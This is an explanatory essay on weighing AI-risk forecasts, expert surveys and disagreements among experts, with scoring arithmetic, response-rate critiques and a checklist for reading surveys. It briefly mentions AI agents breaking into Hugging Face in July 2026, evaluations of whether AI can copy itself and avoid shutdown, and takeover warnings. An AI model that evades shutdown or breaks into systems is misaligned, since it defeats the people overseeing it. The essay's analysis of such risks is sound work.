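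The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. A summary Hadshar wrote with the institute reports 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists, but her table has 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons, with prizes for good arguments. The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant dates it used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also guess what the other participants will predict and earn more for guessing well.

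The table gives the median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
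| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's view during four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

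People who did well at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI specialists, although only five specialists were in that group. These scores are not a strong reason to prefer the low figures, because superforecasters outscored specialists only by being better at guessing one another's answers. They are a fairly small circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may already know what their friends think.

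The two groups were closer on how to spend money. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both gave AI the largest share. The median superforecaster thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but a superforecaster can believe that and still think too few people are working on AI.

### How the early forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields had been almost equally accurate, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Members of the public did far worse. Their average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. As in Tetlock's first study, some knowledge or practice clearly helped, but the kind made little difference.

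Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which made the rules hard to beat. A rule that assumes no change will score well every year until something changes, so its success is no reason to think a catastrophe is unlikely.

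Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The questions covered three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted high-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025.

| What happened | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
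| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The specialists' better forecasts on AI don't necessarily mean that they understand it better. They did worse than superforecasters on green technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Specialists were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. One explanation is that specialists expect technology to move fast, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen.

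### What the Olympiad result is worth

The Olympiad forecast is the best-known miss. The specialists' Brier score was (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84, and the superforecasters' was (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95. Both are much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

Dividing the two probabilities gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the event favours one forecaster over the other. Here it is 8.6 / 2.3, or about 3.7. If you had trusted both groups equally on the pace of AI, you would now put about 79% on the specialists. If AI had missed the gold medal, the ratio would have been 97.7 / 91.4, or 1.07 in the superforecasters' favour, which is negligible. Bold forecasts about unlikely events tend to produce long stretches of tiny gains and an occasional large loss.

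A ratio of 3.7 is modest evidence, and there are reasons to discount it further. Perfectly calibrated forecasters who say 2.3% will still see the event happen about once in 43 tries, and people talk about this forecast because it failed the worst. Adding the benchmarks helps less than it seems to. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that treats them as independent. All four forecasts missed largely because language models improved faster than people expected in 2022.

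Someone can also be right about how fast AI will advance and wrong about how dangerous it will be. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour, or to transform the world as profoundly, had arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' median was therefore still much lower than the specialists' when both groups made the same assumption about timing.

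The institute also checked whether participants' accuracy was correlated with their views of the long-range risks, and found that all the correlations were close to zero. With 38 questions and a few dozen AI specialists, it could have missed a weak relationship, but the results don't support a claim that good forecasters are either worried or calm about these risks.

A separate survey by AI Digest had a similar result. It asked 421 people, mostly early in their careers and worried about AI, to forecast how AI would develop during 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the answers, found that the forecasts were close to the actual results on most benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. But respondents expected three leading AI companies to reach combined annualized revenue of $16 billion,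 and the true figure was $30.4 billion. People who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later, so the year's results did not discredit either group.

### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

In April and May 2023, the institute studied why people disagree by bringing together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 who were not. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute work together. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the work, and others in the effective altruism community recommended the concerned participants, all of whom were specialists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

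The concerned group and the sceptics estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. This is narrower than Carlsmith's definition, because humanity losing all power to AI would not count by itself. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

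Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years do not seem to explain it either. Participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

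Even a fairly informative question can barely change a person's estimate. In an example from the institute, someone starts with an estimate of 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of a reassuring answer, which would lower it to 6.2%. The more likely result, at 80%, is that the estimate rises to 29.7% and the person ends up slightly more worried.

Much of the disagreement was about time. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would exceed people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. They put the chance of AI doing severe harm, such as halving the population, within the next thousand years at 40% (the concerned group) and 30% (the sceptics). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from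 the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, which is the second-species argument. No result due by 2030 can settle which starting point is better.

The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face looks like at least a partial demonstration, and it would be worth asking all eleven sceptics whether it changed their views.

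### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the institute has also regularly surveyed the same group of people, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Unlike one-off surveys of AI researchers, this lets the institute track how members' views change and score their forecasts as outcomes become known. The panel began with 339 experts, about 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the public. Payment depends partly on accuracy, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

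Murphy and colleagues chose experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult. These include the most-cited AI researchers, prominent economists, people who built leading models or work at well-funded AI companies, and researchers at influential policy institutes. In Ballantyne's terms, this selects for standing, though many of them will also have the evidence and skills. Few replied. In industry, for example, only 57 of the 1,640 people on the list had completed a survey. The researchers reweighted the answers to match the people they had meant to reach. This corrects for observable differences, such as career stage, but not for differences in how worried people were.

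The four kinds of expert gave much the same forecasts, although individuals disagreed widely. Knowing whether someone is an economist or a computer scientist is therefore little help in guessing what they expect from AI.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, again defined as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

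| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, without any assumption about speed, its panel of experts gave estimates of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The AI specialists in the 2022 tournament had estimated 5% for 2050. The two groups were made up of different people, so the lower figure does not show that experts have become calmer. The tournament drew specialists who wanted to spend months on existential risk, while the panel drew well-known people in AI and economics, so an organiser's choice of experts can more than halve the estimate.

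Both experts and superforecasters thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

In the panel's first survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the best match. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics on an online forum pointed out that the question asked for a share of votes, which is not a probability. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 15% would choose it even if it did not. That person should answer about 23% (0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 15), despite believing that the chance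 of rapid progress is only 10%.

The institute corrected the wording to say that experts expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". It defended the question because researchers can score a forecast of votes but would struggle to score a forecast of something as vague as rapid progress. The correction could not repair the answers, since at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question and others probably did too. This does not affect the 2026 risk figures, because they assume a scenario and do not depend on how likely it is. But nobody could use the 23% to combine the slow and rapid figures into one estimate.

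### Forecasts that events overtook

In its survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of work by a human expert, that an AI system can complete 80% of the time. The best system then managed 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The experts did not expect systems to manage eight-hour tasks until 2030. That forecast also looks too slow, because by December 2026 AI systems were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, although they may have succeeded less than 80% of the time.

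A larger surprise came in mathematics. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, only one of which had been solved by then. The experts' median forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI followed in November 2026. If that proof counts as a "yes", the Brier scores for the three dates are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16.

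Some panelists gave low numbers because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award, which they thought made 2027 and 2030 nearly impossible whatever AI could do. Their numbers don't show that they misjudged AI. Others doubted AI's ability, including one specialist who wrote that current AI did not seem able to do that kind of creative mathematics "at all". The forecast required knowing both how hard these problems are and how fast AI is improving, and people who understand the first may know little about the second. A quarter of the experts anticipated what happened, giving at least 50% for 2030, but nobody could have picked them out beforehand by their field.

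Even a well-worded forecasting question can exclude important events. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count, because the models had already been released.

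### How far a good record carries

A senator's staff should give real weight to a proven forecaster's answer on a question that will resolve within a year or two, and more weight to the median of several such answers. They should also compare these forecasts with what would happen if the present trend continued. A good record on similar questions matters more than fame when the question is whether a particular bill will pass or how much AI companies will earn next year. Test questions can also help decide how much weight to give each member of a panel.

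Such forecasts are becoming easier to produce. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which ten professionals finished ahead of the ten best AI forecasters, but by a margin so small that it could easily have been chance. The Forecasting Research Institute now publishes risk estimates from a group of language models. But Alexander says researchers still need to learn how the models' success declines on less ordinary questions. Nobody has yet scored a model or a person on a global catastrophe caused by AI.

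Waiting will not help much in deciding which group to trust. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 99.27% probability that AI would cause no catastrophe by 2050, and its AI specialists gave 95%. If no catastrophe occurs, that outcome would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.04. Someone who trusted the two groups equally in 2022 would then trust the superforecasters 51% to 49%.

A forecasting record can still be relevant to a distant risk if it covers one of the steps that lead to it. Forecasters in 2022 clearly expected AI to improve more slowly than it has, and the superforecasters' answers show that faster progress would raise their estimate of extinction several times over. Anyone who quotes their 0.38% estimate today should say how fast they assumed AI would improve, and find out whether they would still give the same figure.

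## Reading surveys of AI experts

Few AI researchers have a scored forecasting record, so people who want to know what they think about the danger usually quote a survey. The results seem to conflict. In January 2024 many newspapers reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, but Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* disputed this. In 2025 Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answered that a survey by a team at University College London "suggests not". In November 2026 Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most capable AI systems.

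### Who answered, and what they answered

The 5% figure comes from AI Impacts, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, though its *FAQ* still lists the 2024 results as "coming soon". For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in one of six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 answered. The 2022 survey covered only two of those venues and had 738 respondents. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% probability to AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The newspapers dropped the second half of that phrase. AI Impacts does not know how much of the 5% is literal extinction, but sees some evidence that the share is low.

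*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the University College London survey, which the team ran in June and July 2024. They picked almost 100,000 authors at random from a public archive of preprints (papers posted before peer review) and analysed 4,260 responses. They also discuss a 2025 report by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, on the views of 1,013 people who had written for or presented at AI conferences. In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only meeting for leaders of work on existential risk surveyed the attendees and received far fewer responses.

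| Who answered | Number | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at six leading AI venues | 2,778 | Probability that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| Authors of AI preprints | 4,260 | The one thing about AI that most worries them | 3% named existential risk |
| Authors and presenters at AI conferences | 1,013 | AI's effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% expected it to be positive |
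| Leaders of work on existential risk | 59 | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | Median 25% |

The first and last questions are similar, but one median is five times the other. The main reason is probably that people who doubt the danger seldom become leaders of the effort to prevent it, though the last question is also slightly broader, and AI improved a great deal between October 2023 and February 2026. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared a set of ideas. An organiser replied that this was fair for an event about existential risk.

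The 5% and the 3% do not conflict, because a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still worry most about fake news. Karanam's headline is therefore stronger than the question can support. O'Donovan and colleagues also sorted the answers into 51 categories, so even the most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6%. They counted "alignment and control", at 4%, separately from existential risk. Because one answer could fall into up to three categories, the two together account for between 4% and 7%.

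Their survey is better evidence that most AI researchers are optimistic. Only 9% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier official survey. But researchers can be both optimistic and worried. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and others, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

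### The people who did not answer

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which includes everyone who started the survey. About 5.3% of the people they invited finished it, and the 4,260 responses they analysed came from 4.3%. AI Impacts compares that 4.3% with its own 15%, although the 15% includes anyone who entered even one response. The fairest comparison is between the shares of invited people who reached the end, which were 14% for AI Impacts and about 5% for O'Donovan and colleagues.

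Even a 15% response rate leaves a lot of room for error. Half of the people who answered the AI Impacts survey gave a probability of at least 5%, and they make up about 7.5% of everyone invited. The share of all invited researchers who would give at least 5% could therefore be anywhere from 7.5%, if everyone who didn't respond would have given a lower number, to 92.5%, if they all would have given a higher one. Neither extreme is plausible, but ruling them out requires evidence about the people who didn't respond.

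AI Impacts has some evidence that people did not take its survey because they feared AI. It offered payment, often $50, and its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. Of those who answered one question, 95% continued to the end. The best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of fear of AI, yet their median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

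People can also decline a survey because they dislike its questions. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich read the questions and declined to answer, according to Scientific American. AI Impacts later asked people why they had declined, and two of the twelve who replied said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Twelve replies are too few to estimate how common this is. The 5% is probably not the result of worried researchers being especially eager to take part, but it may be a little higher because scornful researchers declined.

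### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents different versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% for a disaster caused by AI advances and 10% for one caused by human inability to control AI. The second cannot be more likely than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a disaster. Respondents favor round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%, but the inconsistency is still a reason not to treat either figure as a measurement.

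Answers about timing were even less consistent. Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of machines being able to take over every job only by 2116. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the second date should not be later than the first.

The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament found an even stronger effect. When they gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", estimates of the chance of extinction fell almost a millionfold. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who meant one in a million would have typed 0% or 1%, not 5%. It also points out that the effect has appeared only once. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows which format gives better estimates.

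Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research and have no known skill at forecasting. The survey does refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, which is one reason AI Impacts ran it. A legislator can cite it against that claim but should not use its estimates as probabilities in a cost-benefit calculation.

### Field's two clusters

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who responded, about 10%, rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

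The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". In the first, people who thought future AI would have no goals of its own also tended to think we could always turn it off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. They also wanted artificial general intelligence sooner. People in the second cluster expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

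Of all the respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least 20% must therefore have agreed with both statements, even though these belong to opposite clusters, so the respondents do not divide into two camps.

The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. The paper's abstract understates how many respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. It gives the figure as only 21%, but in the text that is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. In the paper's table, 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves 16% who knew a little about it. The share who had heard of it is therefore at least 37%, plus those in the 63% who had only heard of it.

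The link between familiarity and concern is also weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23. Squaring this gives about 0.05, so familiarity statistically accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Among respondents who knew the idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

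Safety researchers made up only 9.3% of the sample, and most of them came from one Cambridge fellowship, which also supported Field's work. The nine average ratings reported for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from just seven people. Their average on the off-switch statement was 1.29, too low for any of the seven to have agreed with it.

The seven safety researchers may account for part of the result. About 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and about four of them agreed with the off-switch statement. If the 25 included all seven safety researchers, about four of the other 18 agreed, or 22%. The gap between those who knew the idea and those who did not would shrink from 26 points to 19, and it would depend on four people's answers.

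A vocabulary test also partly measures which branch of a subject someone works in. Safety researchers were less familiar than the others with some ideas from mainstream machine learning, and 41% of all respondents knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a standard statistical model. Few people would conclude that these respondents' opinions on machine learning are uninformed.

### Learning and selection

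Even if the link between familiarity and concern is real, it could mean that reading about AI safety made people concerned, or that people who were already concerned did the reading and took jobs in the field.

Philosophy of religion has the same problem. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers, about 72% of specialists in the subject accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with about 15% of philosophers overall. But religious students are much more likely to choose the subject. Unless we know what the specialists believed before they began, their agreement is weak evidence that the arguments for God's existence are good, even though they know those arguments better than their colleagues do.

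Selection can create a large majority opinion in a field without anyone learning anything. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 computer science students, 200 are worried about AI. If 10% of the worried students and 1% of the others go into AI safety, the field gains 20 worried people and 8 unworried ones. About 71% of the new researchers are worried, compared with 20% of the students they came from.

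The evidence so far does not settle whether learning or selection is the right explanation. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher probabilities of disaster than people who had not, so neither seems to have had a large effect on the median among conference authors.

Field also ran an experiment in which each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not enough to rule out chance. The experiment was too small and brief to refute the idea that learning causes concern. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, and none spent more than a few minutes on it.

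A better study would start with people who have not yet chosen a field. A university could take more applications for a semester-long AI safety course than it has places, and admit students by lottery. Researchers would measure every applicant's concern before the lottery and again a year later, including those who dropped out. If the admitted students became more concerned than the rest, the course caused it. If the two groups ended up alike, but the most worried applicants were the ones who later took jobs in AI safety, selection would explain the pattern. The study would need about 90 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of half a point on Field's scale.

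Even then, a course could make students more worried by being persuasive rather than right. The researchers should therefore also teach the best sceptical arguments, and check whether the winners also got better at predicting the results of experiments on AI systems.

### Several fields, the same questions

Surveys of economists are hard to compare with surveys of AI researchers because the questions are rarely the same. In 2026 researchers avoided this problem by putting the same questions to economists, people working in AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the American public. The questions covered AI's effects on economic growth, productivity, employment and inequality. Respondents gave an overall forecast and a separate one that assumed rapid AI progress.

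The separate forecasts help to show why people disagree. The researchers illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters of economic growth in 2030.

| | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8% | 2% | 4.4% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

If B accepted A's 40% chance of rapid progress and kept her own views on the economy, her forecast would rise to 3.8%, closing about two thirds of the gap between them. If she instead accepted A's views on the economy and kept her own 10% chance of rapid progress, her forecast would fall to 2.6%, slightly further from A's. These two would therefore learn more from someone who understands AI progress than from another economist. An economist would be more useful to two forecasters who agreed about AI but disagreed about how rapid progress affects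 growth.

An overall forecast of AI's economic effects doesn't show which parts rest on the forecaster's expertise, because an economist has to guess how fast AI will improve and an engineer has to guess how the economy will respond. When a study forecasts the pace of progress and its effects separately, a reader can give more weight to AI specialists on the pace and to economists on the effects.

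The groups still differ in how hard they were to join. To count as an economist, someone needed a doctorate, a job in economics, and either several hundred citations or a post at a leading institution, with a separate route for famous economists. People in the industry group only had to work at a company that builds or applies frontier AI. The researchers sent more than 2,200 invitations to people in industry and got 27 participants. They sent nearly 600 to think tank staff and got 24. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which found little difference between fields, had similar trouble getting people in industry to reply. If the few who answer are unusual, comparing the groups may show how survey respondents differ rather than how the fields differ.

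### How the mix changes an average

Suppose machine-learning researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% on average, and safety researchers put it at 30%. If safety researchers make up a tenth of the sample, the average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30, or 7.5%. If they make up half, the average rises to 17.5%, even though neither group's estimates have changed.

A change in the mix of respondents can even reverse a trend. Both groups might become less worried over the next two years, so that machine-learning researchers average 4% and safety researchers 25%. If the field of AI safety also grows, and its members come to make up 30% of the sample, the new average is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 25, or 10.3%. A newspaper could then report that experts are more worried than before, although both groups are less worried.

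The mix of respondents usually affects a median less than a mean. If everyone in the example gave their group's average, the median would stay at the machine-learning researchers' figure until safety researchers made up more than half the sample, and would then jump to theirs. AI Impacts reports medians, and its risk figures hardly changed when its survey expanded from two venues to six, which suggests that the new mix made little difference. But a median can also hide a worried minority. In the same survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

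Nobody can say what the correct mix of experts is, because it depends on what expertise the question needs. Safety researchers are better qualified to judge whether tests would catch a deceptive model than to predict how much an AI company will earn. If the groups are large enough, reading each group's results separately is safer than relying on one average for "experts".

### A checklist

1. Find out whom the researchers invited, and think about which relevant people were not on the list.
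2. Divide the number of usable responses by the number of invitations. Published response rates may count people who only opened the survey.
3. Look for evidence about the people who did not respond, such as a comparison with respondents who have little interest in the subject.
4. Read the exact question, including its definitions and its deadline, and compare it with the headline.
5. Check whether another wording of the question produced a different answer.
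6. Look for separate results for each group, and count the people in it. Seven safety researchers cannot speak for a field.
7. If the survey claims to show a trend, check that the same kinds of people answered each time.
8. Compare the abstract with the tables.
9. Note when people answered. Opinions about AI from October 2023 are three years old, and respondents had not seen agents break into a company.
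10. Ask what drew the respondents into their field, and whether they already held their present view when they joined.

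## Choosing between experts who disagree

A senator who has read the surveys still has to decide between Hinton and LeCun. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that Hinton said in November 2026 that people are creating "alien beings" that could threaten mankind. CBS News used Bengio's warning that month as a headline, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. In October, LeCun told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover is science fiction.

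How can a layperson tell which of several apparent experts to trust? Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. The philosopher John Hardwig thought that a layperson's trust in an expert has to be blind. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman looked for evidence that could make it less blind. He listed five kinds: how well each expert argues, how many other experts agree with them, how people who judge experts rate them, what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

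### Performance in argument

Only specialists can check most of an expert's premises, so a novice can seldom tell whether the argument is sound. She can still learn something from how the experts debate. If one expert answers all the other's evidence but gets no answers to their own, Goldman thinks the novice has some reason to believe that this expert knows more. He puts less trust in quick, smooth replies because a coached witness can give them.

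Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, describes a failure that is easier to spot. Someone who denies evolution says there are no fossils of animals partway between species. A palaeontologist lists a series that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats that there are no such fossils. A listener needs no knowledge of fossils to notice that the denier has not addressed the palaeontologist's evidence. If he had said that two of the animals were reptiles, he would have been wrong, but he would have been responding to it.

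LeCun passes Anderson's test on the July break-in, because blaming leaky sandboxes is a reply, whether or not it is correct. He did less well in Seoul, where, according to 박, he said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software development, it only reproduces what people already know. But the warnings are about future systems. In November, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). LeCun's exception for software is also important, because Kokotajlo says companies plan to reach superintelligence by automating AI research, much of which is writing software.

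A senator can notice both gaps without knowing how to train a neural network. She should ask LeCun about them before deciding he has lost the argument, especially since he also expects AI to advance gradually. "Alien beings" and "huge dangers" are conclusions, so she should ask Hinton and Bengio for their reasons too.

Neil Levy doubts that performance in debate is much use for choosing between experts in a long-running dispute. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), he argues that a well-prepared debater will outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert also debates well. Watching a debate is therefore a poor way to identify the better scientist, though it can show that someone has dodged a question.

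### Agreement and ratings

Two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award are worried about AI and one is not. By Goldman's reasoning, a senator should not settle the matter by counting them. When the numbers are fairly even, the reliability of the people on each side and the independence of their views matter more than the count. Surveys of larger groups have not found a consensus either. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until the vast majority of a diverse group of researchers agree.

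Ratings by other experts include degrees, prizes and appointments. Anderson uses these to rank people in a hierarchy with eight levels. Laypeople are at the bottom, and scientists from other fields are only a little higher. Active researchers in the field are well above both, and the field's prize-winning leaders are at the top. She thinks anyone with web access can work out a speaker's level.

If the field is machine learning, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are all at the top, so the hierarchy is no help in choosing between them. If the field is how to control systems more capable than people, a Turing Award is much less relevant, and Christiano, who has worked on that problem for years, may rank above all three. The senator would have to decide which field the question belongs to before using the ratings. Levy adds that most lasting disputes have people with excellent credentials on both sides.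 For example, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped the campaign to cast doubt on climate science.

### How interests change the weight of a statement

Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Among reports funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the difference may be because companies choose to study their most promising drugs. Even so, an unfavourable report funded by a drug company deserves attention.

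Most people in the AI dispute have something at stake. LeCun founded a company, AMI Labs, and *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) describes him criticising rival laboratories while raising $1 billion for his own venture. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop safer AI, and donors are more likely to support it if they think AI is dangerous. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has less to gain financially, but he is now known for his warnings. A senator who knows about these interests still does not know how much to discount what each man says.

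A simple calculation can help. The weight of a statement depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to make it if the danger were real than if it were not:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if the danger is real ÷ chance of it if not)

Suppose you begin with a 5% probability that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 19. A warning that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not changes the odds to 2 to 19, a probability of about 9.5%. A warning that is six times as likely changes them to 6 to 19, or 24%.

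A statement is weaker evidence if the speaker's interests would lead them to make it whether or not it was true. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Speaker and statement | Chance of saying it if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Ratio | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist with nothing at stake gives a warning | 80% | 40% | 2 | 9.5% |
| Company head gives a reassurance | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 3.8% |
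| Safety researcher whose funding depends on the risk gives a warning | 95% | 70% | 1.36 | 6.7% |
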